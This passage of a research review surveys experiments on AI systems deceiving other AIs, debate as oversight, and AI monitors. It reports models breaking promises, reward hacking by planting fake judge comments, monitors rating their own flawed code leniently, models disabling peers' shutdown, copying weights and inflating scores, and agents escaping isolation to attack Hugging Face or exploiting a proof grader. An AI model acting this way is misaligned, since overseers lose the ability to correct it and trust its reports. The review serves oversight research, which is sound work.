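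Even a fairly good check would flag many innocent agents in this game. Each of the 12 agents has a one-in-six chance of being a saboteur, so there are two saboteurs on an average day. A check that flags 90% of saboteurs and 20% of innocent agents would flag an average of 1.8 saboteurs and 2 innocent agents, so more than half of the agents it flagged would be innocent.

Honest mistakes looked like sabotage, which made the agents' task harder. Saboteurs made mistakes too, and Claude Haiku 4.5 announced its plan in the group chat. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the only saboteurs to get an egg past the others, each on its second attempt. Since the rules told saboteurs to deceive, their success shows that they were able to deceive but not that they were inclined to do so unprompted.

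### Who decides what counts as deception

A model usually does the labelling, because the experiments produce far more text than people can read. Milkowski and Weninger used Gemini, which agreed with human labels 86% of the time in a sample of 50 statements. Gemini and ChatGPT agreed on 64%. Two people agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so a label may be disputed even when the model matches human judgement well.

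Labels of deception are more reliable when the statement can be checked against other evidence. The auditor in the Bidding Arena could see that a bidder lacked the experience it claimed. *When Agents Lie* compares announcements with private plans, which is better than judging the announcements by their tone. But a model writes the plan because the prompt asks for one, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the plan may not reflect what determines the model's choice.

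Deception rates also depend on whether a study counts turns or whole sessions. An agent that deceives in a third of its turns has an 87% chance of doing so at least once in five turns, if each turn is independent. When GPT-5 and Gemini bid against each other in the Bidding Arena, 34% of turns and 86% of sessions contained deception. It would therefore be wrong to compare one study's rate per session with another's rate per message.

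Withholding information is harder to count than lying. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of deceptive behaviour in language models, separates fabrication from omission and also sorts deception by its subject, such as facts, future commitments or the model's own objectives. An omission leaves no false statement to label, and it is deceptive only if the agent kept quiet in order to create or preserve a false belief. Researchers therefore need to know what the agent knew and why it stayed silent, or they will also count agents that had nothing to say.

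Results from role-play are still relevant, because deployed agents have roles too. A company might tell an agent to act as its buyer and get the lowest price. If the agent lies because it has learned that tough negotiators do, the supplier loses as much as it would from any other lie. But a result may not hold for agents given a different role. Researchers can test this by keeping the facts and payoffs the same and changing only the description of the agent's character.

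### Do models lie more to other models, or as they become more capable?

These experiments can't show whether models are more honest with people than with other AIs, because none compares human and AI partners in the same situation. In one small, separate experiment, a model that could escape blame by lying did so more often when an AI was reviewing its account than when a person was. If this is true of other models, tests with human questioners would underestimate how often models mislead AI monitors.

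The evidence on whether more capable models deceive more is mixed. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, the larger Qwen3-235B broke 56.6% of its promises, almost twice the rate of Qwen3-30B. But GPT-5 broke 63.9%, slightly less than the smaller GPT-5-mini at 66.7%. In the Bidding Arena, the three models built to reason step by step deceived in 51% of turns on average before revising, compared with 45% for the other three, although Grok 4, one of the reasoning models, had the lowest rate of all six.

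A weaker model may also keep a promise because it doesn't work out how to profit from breaking it. In one of the promise games, each player earns $3 per unit of the lowest effort anyone makes and pays $2 per unit of their own effort. Suppose a model has promised an effort of 5 and the lowest promise among the others is 2. The model would lose $4 if it kept its promise, but it would earn $2 if it cut its effort to 2, at no cost to the others. Shi and colleagues found that models missed such opportunities mainly in games that required this kind of arithmetic. A rising rate of broken promises could therefore reflect better calculation rather than a greater willingness to deceive.

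The gap between models' ability to deceive and their ability to detect deception may matter more for oversight. Milkowski and Weninger cite earlier research in which reasoning models were often good at deceiving but worse at noticing it. If that gap persists, a monitor as capable as the system it watches could still be at a disadvantage.

### From games to deployed agents

The experiments show that models from several developers will mislead other models without being told to lie, at least when a prompt gives them a goal that deception helps them reach. Claude Opus 5.5's false soda price suggests that newer models still do this. But Shi and colleagues warn against using their deception rates as estimates for deployed systems, and the same caution applies to the other studies.

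One reason is that researchers choose games in which lying can benefit an agent, while most of a deployed agent's messages may offer no such opportunity. If an agent lied in half of the situations where lying would benefit it, and one message in 200 arose in such a situation, it would lie in only 0.25% of its messages. That would still be 2,500 lies per million messages, concentrated where the agent has most to gain from lying.

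Long tasks may be a better guide to ordinary work than single games. *LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a series of connected tasks in which one agent did the work, another supervised it and a separate auditor reviewed the whole record afterwards. Across 11 models, deception varied by model and rose when events put the working agent under pressure. It also eroded the supervisor's trust.

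The auditor found chains of deception that no single exchange would have revealed. A monitor that checks each message separately could miss both these chains and the silences in the settlement experiment. To catch them, it would need to compare an agent's reports over time with what the agent knew when it wrote them.

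## Does debate lead the judge to the truth when a debater lies?

The supervisor in that simulation had to notice the working agent's deception without help. Debate gives a second system a reason to point out deception, and researchers have tested this with people and with AI models as judges. In many of these tests, the researchers tell one debater to defend a false answer, so they know which debater is misleading the judge. These tests don't show whether that debater would have misled the judge without being told to.

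### Judges who can't see the text

The first strong results came from questions about short stories. In the set-up that Julian Michael describes in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, two debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, but the judge hasn't. Each debater defends one of two answers and can use certified quotes, so the judge knows that the quoted words appear in the story. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

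In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues report that AI judges answered 76% of such questions correctly after a debate and 48% without one. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but not as single advisers got better at persuading.

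*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested debate on tasks such as mathematics and coding, in which the judge could see the whole problem. On these tasks, debate did little better than letting the judge answer alone, and sometimes did worse.

A judge who hasn't read the story lacks facts, which the debaters can supply by quoting it. Suppose the question is whether a character knew about a theft. The dishonest debater quotes her saying she was asleep, and the honest one quotes a later line in which she admits she was watching. The judge can tell which quote matters more by reading them. When a judge has all the evidence and lacks only skill, the debaters can add only reasoning, which the judge has to assess with the same limited skill that made the question hard. Debate helps such a judge only if it narrows the dispute to something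 the judge can check.

Some of the early gains therefore came from finding evidence rather than detecting lies. That still helps an overseer with more logs than anyone can read, but we can infer less from these gains about work that is too difficult for the overseer to understand.

### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied judges who could see everything. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer. The same model also played a critic, which agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the first model.

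The table shows how often each model could solve the problems alone, and how many points debate added to the judge's score. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
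| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

In the three pairs where debate helped, it mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong answers. The critic in those pairs was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once the critic had spoken, treating its opinion as testimony. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

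Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers can't fully separate these two conditions from general ability. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an update that adds mathematics problems, they say debate helps once the judge's ability passes a certain level. The experiment is also better evidence about mistakes than about lies, because nobody told the first model to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

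### Training against a judge that makes mistakes

A judge's errors matter more in training, because a model can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly approves. Earning more reward this way, without getting better at the task, is called reward hacking. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems without an opponent, using another model's approval as the reward. In one pairing, the judge's approval rate rose from 57% to 91% while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. A stronger judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

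Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, added an opponent to reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, who solved a competition mathematics problem, and Bob, who read her solution and wrote a short critique. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The judge stayed fixed while the debaters were trained.

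The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. They tracked reward hacking through the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If the judge accepts *a* right solutions and *c* wrong ones, and rejects *b* right solutions and *d* wrong ones, the correlation is

(*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)].

The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth is 1 if the judge is perfect and 0 if the two are unrelated. Suppose 70 of Alice's 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones, which gives a correlation of 0.63. If Alice learns to write more convincingly, the judge might accept 69 right solutions and 27 wrong ones. Her approval rate would rise from 75% to 96% even though she solves no more problems than before, and the correlation would drop to 0.20.

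Without Bob, the correlation fell steadily during training. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. She learned to insert comments that posed as the judge's own, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. With Bob, the correlation held up much longer, and her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers themselves reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

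The two-point improvement is small and is based on only three training runs without a critic and four with one. The lasting accuracy matters more, because developers would use an AI judge mainly where they have no answer key, so they couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

Bob was told to confirm correct solutions, but his reward depended on Alice losing, and he learned to quibble over the wording of problems instead of critiquing honestly. In early trials without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words worked, but they could also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

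The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. Bob then made up quotes and accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the verdicts more reliable, although she too used capital letters and made accusations.

In the most direct test of lying, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. She did at first, but training taught her to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and her peak accuracy was about the same as without the instruction. This happened with and without Bob, so his critiques can't be the whole reason. When the researchers also told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, he kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing him, but Alice still improved.

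A prompt is a mild source of dishonesty, and Kenton and colleagues did not test a model that had acquired a deceptive aim in training. They also did not test tasks without checkable answers. They scored only final answers, so a correct answer reached by bad reasoning counted as a success.

It isn't clear how much training the critic needs. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by sampling many solutions and critiques and keeping those that did best with the judge. On programming and formal proof problems, choosing solutions by the judge's approval alone made them less accurate. Adding a critic reduced this loss of accuracy, but choosing the strongest critiques brought no measurable further gain. But in preliminary trials by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that stayed fixed did no better than having none.

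The difference may come from how long Alice has to adapt. A model in training can learn what a fixed critic overlooks, just as the selfish agent learned to exploit its frozen team. Choosing the best of 20 solutions gives a model much less opportunity to adapt. Arcadia Alignment's main results also cover only 28 questions, which may be too few to detect a small benefit from better critiques.

### Judges with beliefs of their own

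Irving and colleagues worried that judges would favour arguments for what they already believed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

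| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. People who heard a single adviser instead of a debate went from 51% to 49%.

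The improvement among people is less impressive than it looks, because they started below 50% and would have gained almost nine points by answering at random the second time. With about 100 people in each condition, a final score of 58% isn't clearly better than chance. The judges' confidence was somewhat informative. In a larger pool that also included people who later discussed the debate in groups, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time.

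Most of the AI judges could already answer most of the questions correctly without a debate, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy. Gemma-3-4B, the smallest judge in the table, could also answer many of them, but it did no better than chance when given both sides' arguments.

Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to start from a true or false view of the topic. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when it started from a true view (91% to 93%) and less accurate when it started from a false one (13% to 8%). Irving and colleagues had feared this bias, but not every model showed it. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% when it started from a false view.

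Panels of seven AI judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. Discussing the debate raised the judges' accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed different models, but it didn't help panels made up of copies of one model. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The researchers also gave the judges in the mixed panels different personas, so the mix of models may not be the only cause of the difference.

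### How much style can change a verdict

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debater can win votes through presentation alone. They used four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had the same story, and neither could invent facts.

For each story, the researchers had a model write an ordinary debate from a plan of the evidence and arguments in each speech. They then had it rewrite one side's later speeches in one of four ways: using professional jargon, using logical fallacies, repeating an early point to anchor the judge's view, or arguing at greater length. The opening speeches and the other side's speeches stayed the same. The manipulated side was right in some debates and wrong in others, so the researchers could separate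 the effect of style from the effect of truth.

Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would otherwise split evenly, that side would win nearly 59% of the time. The estimates for each type of manipulation ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant.

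The content was not perfectly fixed, because the longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason and the anchoring speeches changed where information appeared. The researchers also tried each manipulated debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed it the other way. The result therefore comes from manipulations already selected for their effect on AI judges.

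The study also didn't test whether lies are easy to refute, because the other side's speeches stayed the same and that debater never had a chance to point out the jargon or the fallacy. Doing so might have helped. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But some of the 88 may have noticed the manipulation only because they already distrusted that side.

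Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The speaking order never changed within a story, so the gap may exist because the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first were easier, rather than because of the order.

### When the debaters are much stronger than the judge

Overseers will need debate most when the debaters are far more capable than they are. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight gets worse as this gap grows. They treated oversight as a contest between a guard and a "Houdini" that tries to get past it, and rated both with the Elo system from chess. If the guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the guard wins with probability

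1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning. A guard rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time.

Each model received separate ratings as a guard and as a Houdini in every game, because a model that lies well may be poor at detecting lies. The researchers compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. A 400-point gap in general rating can correspond to a much smaller or larger gap in a particular game.

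In debate, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge, probably because the debater telling the truth had improved too. In the party game Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden killer. More capable models were better in both roles, but they improved more as villagers than as killers.

For a general gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimate these success rates for the overseer:

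| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate's lead comes mostly from the higher success rate of random guessing in that game. A debate has two possible verdicts, so a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while a guard who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. At this gap, the debate judge is right only 1.7 percentage points more often than by guessing.

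The estimates also allow for chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so a chain of three steps that each succeed 80% of the time succeeds 51% of the time. For each game, Engels and colleagues used the number of steps that gave the best result. Their models date from early 2025 or before, and their debates used only 20 questions from each of four datasets, so the downward trend is more informative than the exact figures.

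The size of the gap may also be the wrong thing to measure. Wang compared 12 pairings of a judge with a model in training, and found that judges that started out better at recognising correct answers tended to be fooled less in the end (a correlation of −0.69). In one planned comparison, the judge with the greater advantage over the model it was judging was fooled 3.5 times sooner. Twelve pairings of small models can't show whether the gap or the judge's own ability matters more, and none included a critic. But in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, too, debate helped the pair with the largest gap in solving ability but not a pair with a much smaller one.

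### Winning, being right and having good reasons

Debate can succeed on three different measures: whether the honest debater wins, whether the judge reaches the right verdict, and whether the judge has good reasons for it. A high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on the others.

When researchers assign the truth to one debater and a falsehood to the other, the honest side wins exactly when the judge is right. But when one AI criticizes another's solution, the critic can win by lying even if the judge is right. Suppose Alice's solution is wrong, and Bob, the critic, can't find her mistake, so he invents a quote to discredit her. The judge correctly rejects the solution, and Bob is rewarded for lying. This teaches him to invent quotes, which he can also use against correct solutions.

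It is harder to measure whether judges have good reasons for their verdicts than whether the verdicts are correct. In Liu and colleagues' study, participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. Many in the second group still named the culprit, perhaps by luck or because they liked the style of the speech. A developer who looked only at verdicts would count them as successes, although a debater could persuade them just as easily with a false case.

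The debaters' answers can also improve while the judge gets worse. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment in which the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, but the other debater's solutions became more accurate. Developers who want only good solutions may accept this, but it is a much more serious problem for those who also rely on the judge to decide whether a system is safe.

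### What would show that lying is harder than refuting a lie

To refute a lie, a debater must find the flaw and get the judge to recognise it. Kenton and colleagues tested these abilities separately by training Bob with the correct answers. When they rewarded him for saying whether Alice was right, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly, so an honest critic can know the truth and still lose the debate. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or that its verdict was too hard to change.

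A fair test would assign the true and false sides at random, train both debaters equally and let each answer the other. It would use the same judge throughout and ask questions the judge can't answer alone. If the honest side won more than half the debates, and its win rate held steady or rose as both debaters became more capable, that would support Irving and colleagues' claim for that kind of question. The studies that hid a story from the judge come closest to this result, but in them the honest side could win by quoting the story.

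The claim would fail for that kind of question if the honest side's share fell to half or less, even though the judge could recognise the flaw when someone neutral pointed it out. If the judge couldn't recognise it even then, the result would show only that the judge was too weak. Researchers would also have to check whether the honest debater could find the flaw, since a debater can lose to an obfuscated argument despite knowing that its conclusion is false.

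## Do AI monitors report the misconduct of other AI systems?

In a debate, the critic gains by exposing a mistake, but a monitor usually works without an opponent, and if it lets misconduct pass, the overseer may never find out. The absence of an alarm could mean that no misconduct occurred, that the monitor missed it, or that the monitor noticed it and did not report it.

### Going easy on one's own work

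Coding assistants often review their own code changes. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are too lenient in such reviews.

Models rated the same action in different parts of a conversation. In the baseline, the action appeared in a new conversation, as part of the user's message. In the other conditions, it appeared as something the model had just done, and the model rated it either in the same reply or when the user asked about it in the next message.

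One experiment used real software problems with automatic tests that show whether a fix works. The researchers measured how often a monitor rated a randomly chosen working fix above a randomly chosen broken one (AUROC). Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Monitors scored 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when they rated their own fix in the next message, and 0.89 when they rated it in the same reply. They therefore ranked about 11 in 100 pairs wrongly in the same reply, compared with 1 in 100 in a new conversation, mainly because they rated broken fixes too generously.

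The bias also affected judgements about safety. The researchers added comments to some programs with instructions to make insecure changes, and kept the cases in which the model obeyed. In one setting, monitors were five times as likely to approve an insecure change when it was presented as their own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Swings from low to high were five to ten times less common.

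Telling a model who had written the code made little difference. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, named another model or gave no author. The bias appeared mainly when the action was among the model's own earlier replies, especially if the model really had produced it. In the coding tests, the bias was much weaker or absent when another model had written the code. Giving the model more time to reason didn't reliably reduce the bias.

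Developers can easily overlook this bias because they often test monitors on fixed examples that people or other models wrote. On such examples, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 even when the format presented the code as its own. A developer who relied on that result would greatly underestimate how often the monitor makes mistakes on code it actually wrote.

The remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation before asking about it. This takes more compute because the model has to process the material again. Khullar and colleagues didn't study long tasks with many steps, so the size of the bias there is unknown. They point out that a monitor can behave as if it were colluding without intending to. Leniency is therefore weak evidence of a hidden aim, and a monitor may still be lenient after hidden aims have been ruled out.

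### Monitors that miss the same things

Starting a new conversation doesn't fill the gaps in a model's knowledge, and a second monitor may have the same gaps. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

Suppose two monitors each miss a share *p* of misconduct, and their misses have a correlation of *r*. They both miss the same case with probability

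*p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*).

If two monitors each miss 10% of misconduct and their misses are independent, both miss the same 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. The table compares choices of second monitor when the first misses 10%.

| Second monitor | Misses alone | Correlation with the first | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 10% | 1 | 10% |
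| Similar model | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Unrelated model | 10% | 0 | 1% |
| Weak unrelated model | 50% | 0 | 5% |

A second monitor that misses half of all misconduct but is unrelated to the first is slightly more useful here than one that misses much less but resembles the first. This comparison leaves out false alarms, which become more common when either monitor can raise one. It also assumes that the watched system doesn't choose when to misbehave. A system trying to hide misconduct would look for cases that both monitors miss, so 1% is close to the best an overseer could hope for.

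### Models that protect other models

A monitor may also recognise a problem and hide it. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, office tasks in which following the instructions would shut down another AI agent, the peer. The researchers did not instruct the models to protect the peer.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a partial replication on the forum LessWrong, describes the six scenarios:

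- In two, the model has to give a grade or score, and an honest one is low enough to trigger the shutdown.
- In another, the model can also edit a settings file that controls whether the shutdown happens.
- In a fourth, researchers compare the model's behaviour when it believes it is being watched with its behaviour when it doesn't.
- In the last two, the model manages files on a server that is about to close. The peer's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are on that server, and the instructions don't allow the model to save them.

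A company file or a memory summary also showed the model how well it had worked with the peer in the past, with a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good relationship, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for a bad one.

All eight models protected the peer in some way, even when the relationship was bad, and did so more when it was good. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports some of the highest rates. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97%. In one trial, Gemini 3 Pro changed the date on the file so it would qualify for transfer.

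Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused the task openly and argued that its peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal harms oversight less than an inflated score does, because the overseer knows that the evaluation is missing.

Some critics suspect that the experiment's design produced the result, perhaps because the models recognised that they were in a simulation. anintent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* relays this criticism from the news site Axios, along with a reply from Yujin Potter: "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation." An inflated score misleads the overseer whatever the motive. But if models behave this way only in what they take to be simulations, the measured rates are weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary work.

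The wording of the prompts is another possible cause. Google DeepMind researchers had found that models almost stopped resisting shutdown when prompts didn't stress the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts didn't stress the goal's importance. The team also ran the file scenarios in software that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often copied the weights. The company and the peer in these trials were still invented.

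The replication tested five of the models, with 50 trials per condition. It confirmed that models protect trusted peers more, but did not confirm the size of the difference. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it repeated its tests of Gemini 3 Flash, possibly because Google had changed the model. The 99.7% figure may therefore be out of date.

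The replication also replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested protected people about as much as they protected AI agents. This suggests that the models had no special loyalty to other AIs. They may have been reluctant to cause harm by giving a bad review, in which case an overseer could get more honest reports by not telling the monitor what will happen to the system it reviews.

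A second monitor could easily catch some of this behaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. In 99% of the cases in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning noted the conflict with its instructions and justified going ahead.

Training may make such behaviour harder to see without making it rarer. The replication followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The combined rate of the four kinds of misbehaviour hardly changed, from 16.3 points to 15.1. The rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, so a developer who checked only for that would have concluded that the training was working. But the rate of behaving honestly only when watched rose from 0.7 to 5.0.

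Models may also favour other models from their own family. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured how often models comforted, helped or protected other models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more often for models from their own family, while Grok 4.3 did so less often for other Groks. The differences, averaged across settings, were as large as 13 percentage points. The researchers say nobody has established a link between this kind of concern and monitors covering for other models.

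*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) proposes removing model names from everything a supervising model reads. That would do little against self-attribution bias, since stating the author hardly changed the ratings in tests of that bias. But in Cassel and colleagues' study, the models learned the other model's identity from a label, so removing the label might reduce this kind of favouritism, and it takes almost no effort.

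### Two groups of agents that saw others cheat

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way, and most of those that joined were trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

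Of 533 agents that were already active on the message board, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", where "HF infra" means Hugging Face's systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it, but this didn't alert anyone.

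Some agents gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the group. The earlier calculations about collusion assumed that each system pursues its own payoff and would therefore break an agreement if the reward for reporting were large enough. Agents that put others' success ahead of their own may not respond to such rewards. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which might explain their behaviour, but METR's agreed scope didn't cover that question.

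*DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes a different reaction. Google DeepMind asked 100 agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and told them to collaborate and not to cheat. In just under an hour, they genuinely solved 37. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that graded the proofs. The system put every accepted proof in a shared library, so other agents could copy the trick, and 27 minutes later the program had accepted proofs for all the remaining problems. 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter audited other agents' work, boycotted the effort or filed complaints.

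| | OpenAI's agents | Google DeepMind's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | About 1,200 on the message board | 100 |
| Model | Mostly one research model | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Contact between agents | Forbidden | Encouraged |
| Rule against cheating | Yes | Yes |
| Took part | Over 90% of 533 already on the board | 14% of all agents |
| Objected | One agent that METR describes as declining | About a quarter |

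The participation rates aren't directly comparable. Many of OpenAI's agents found the message board while looking for ways to cheat, so the agents on it were more inclined to cheat than the tens of thousands of agents that started. DeepMind's figure covers every agent in the experiment.

The agents' incentives may also have differed. An ExploitGym agent could use whatever the others discovered about the scoring. In DeepMind's experiment, each fake proof used up a problem that an honest agent might have solved, which gave honest agents a reason to complain. If this explains the difference, overseers should arrange tasks so that one agent's cheating leaves the others worse off. But the models differed too, so we can't tell from these two cases which explanation is right.

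Copies of a model don't always act alike. DeepMind's agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet some cheated, some objected and most did neither. Each had its own persona, and they may have come across the exploit in different circumstances. This variety supports Drexler's hope that a single defector can expose the rest. But somebody has to read the complaint in time and check it, because agents also accuse innocent ones, as they did in AI Village.

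### AI reviewers at work

Neither group of agents had the job of monitoring the others. METR's investigation shows how AI systems performed in a similar job. The investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and estimate that this used about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

These AI reviewers often took the side of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the change look harmless. The reviewer didn't clearly call this malicious and deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

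METR found no cases of its reviewers lying, but isn't confident it would have noticed. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, supplying about 5% of the agents. The investigators think a careful person would have avoided most of the reviewers' errors, but people couldn't have read so much material in the time available.

A monitor also depends on the records it receives, so even an honest one would report a false record as if it were true. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. These were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer rather than people.

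Misconduct is even harder to spot when it consists of doing a job badly. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its monitors mostly missed it when GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse work on some safety research.

The public record of the Hugging Face incident is also incomplete. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Santos Paulo that the outside investigators had limited access and a "very tightly bracketed" scope. METR likewise says its scope excluded the question of whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

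### Looking for collusion inside the models

Agents that cooperate in secret may leave nothing in their messages for a monitor to report. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, looked for collusion in the agents' internal states instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Run simulated committee discussions in which some agents have instructions to collude, and record every agent's activations.
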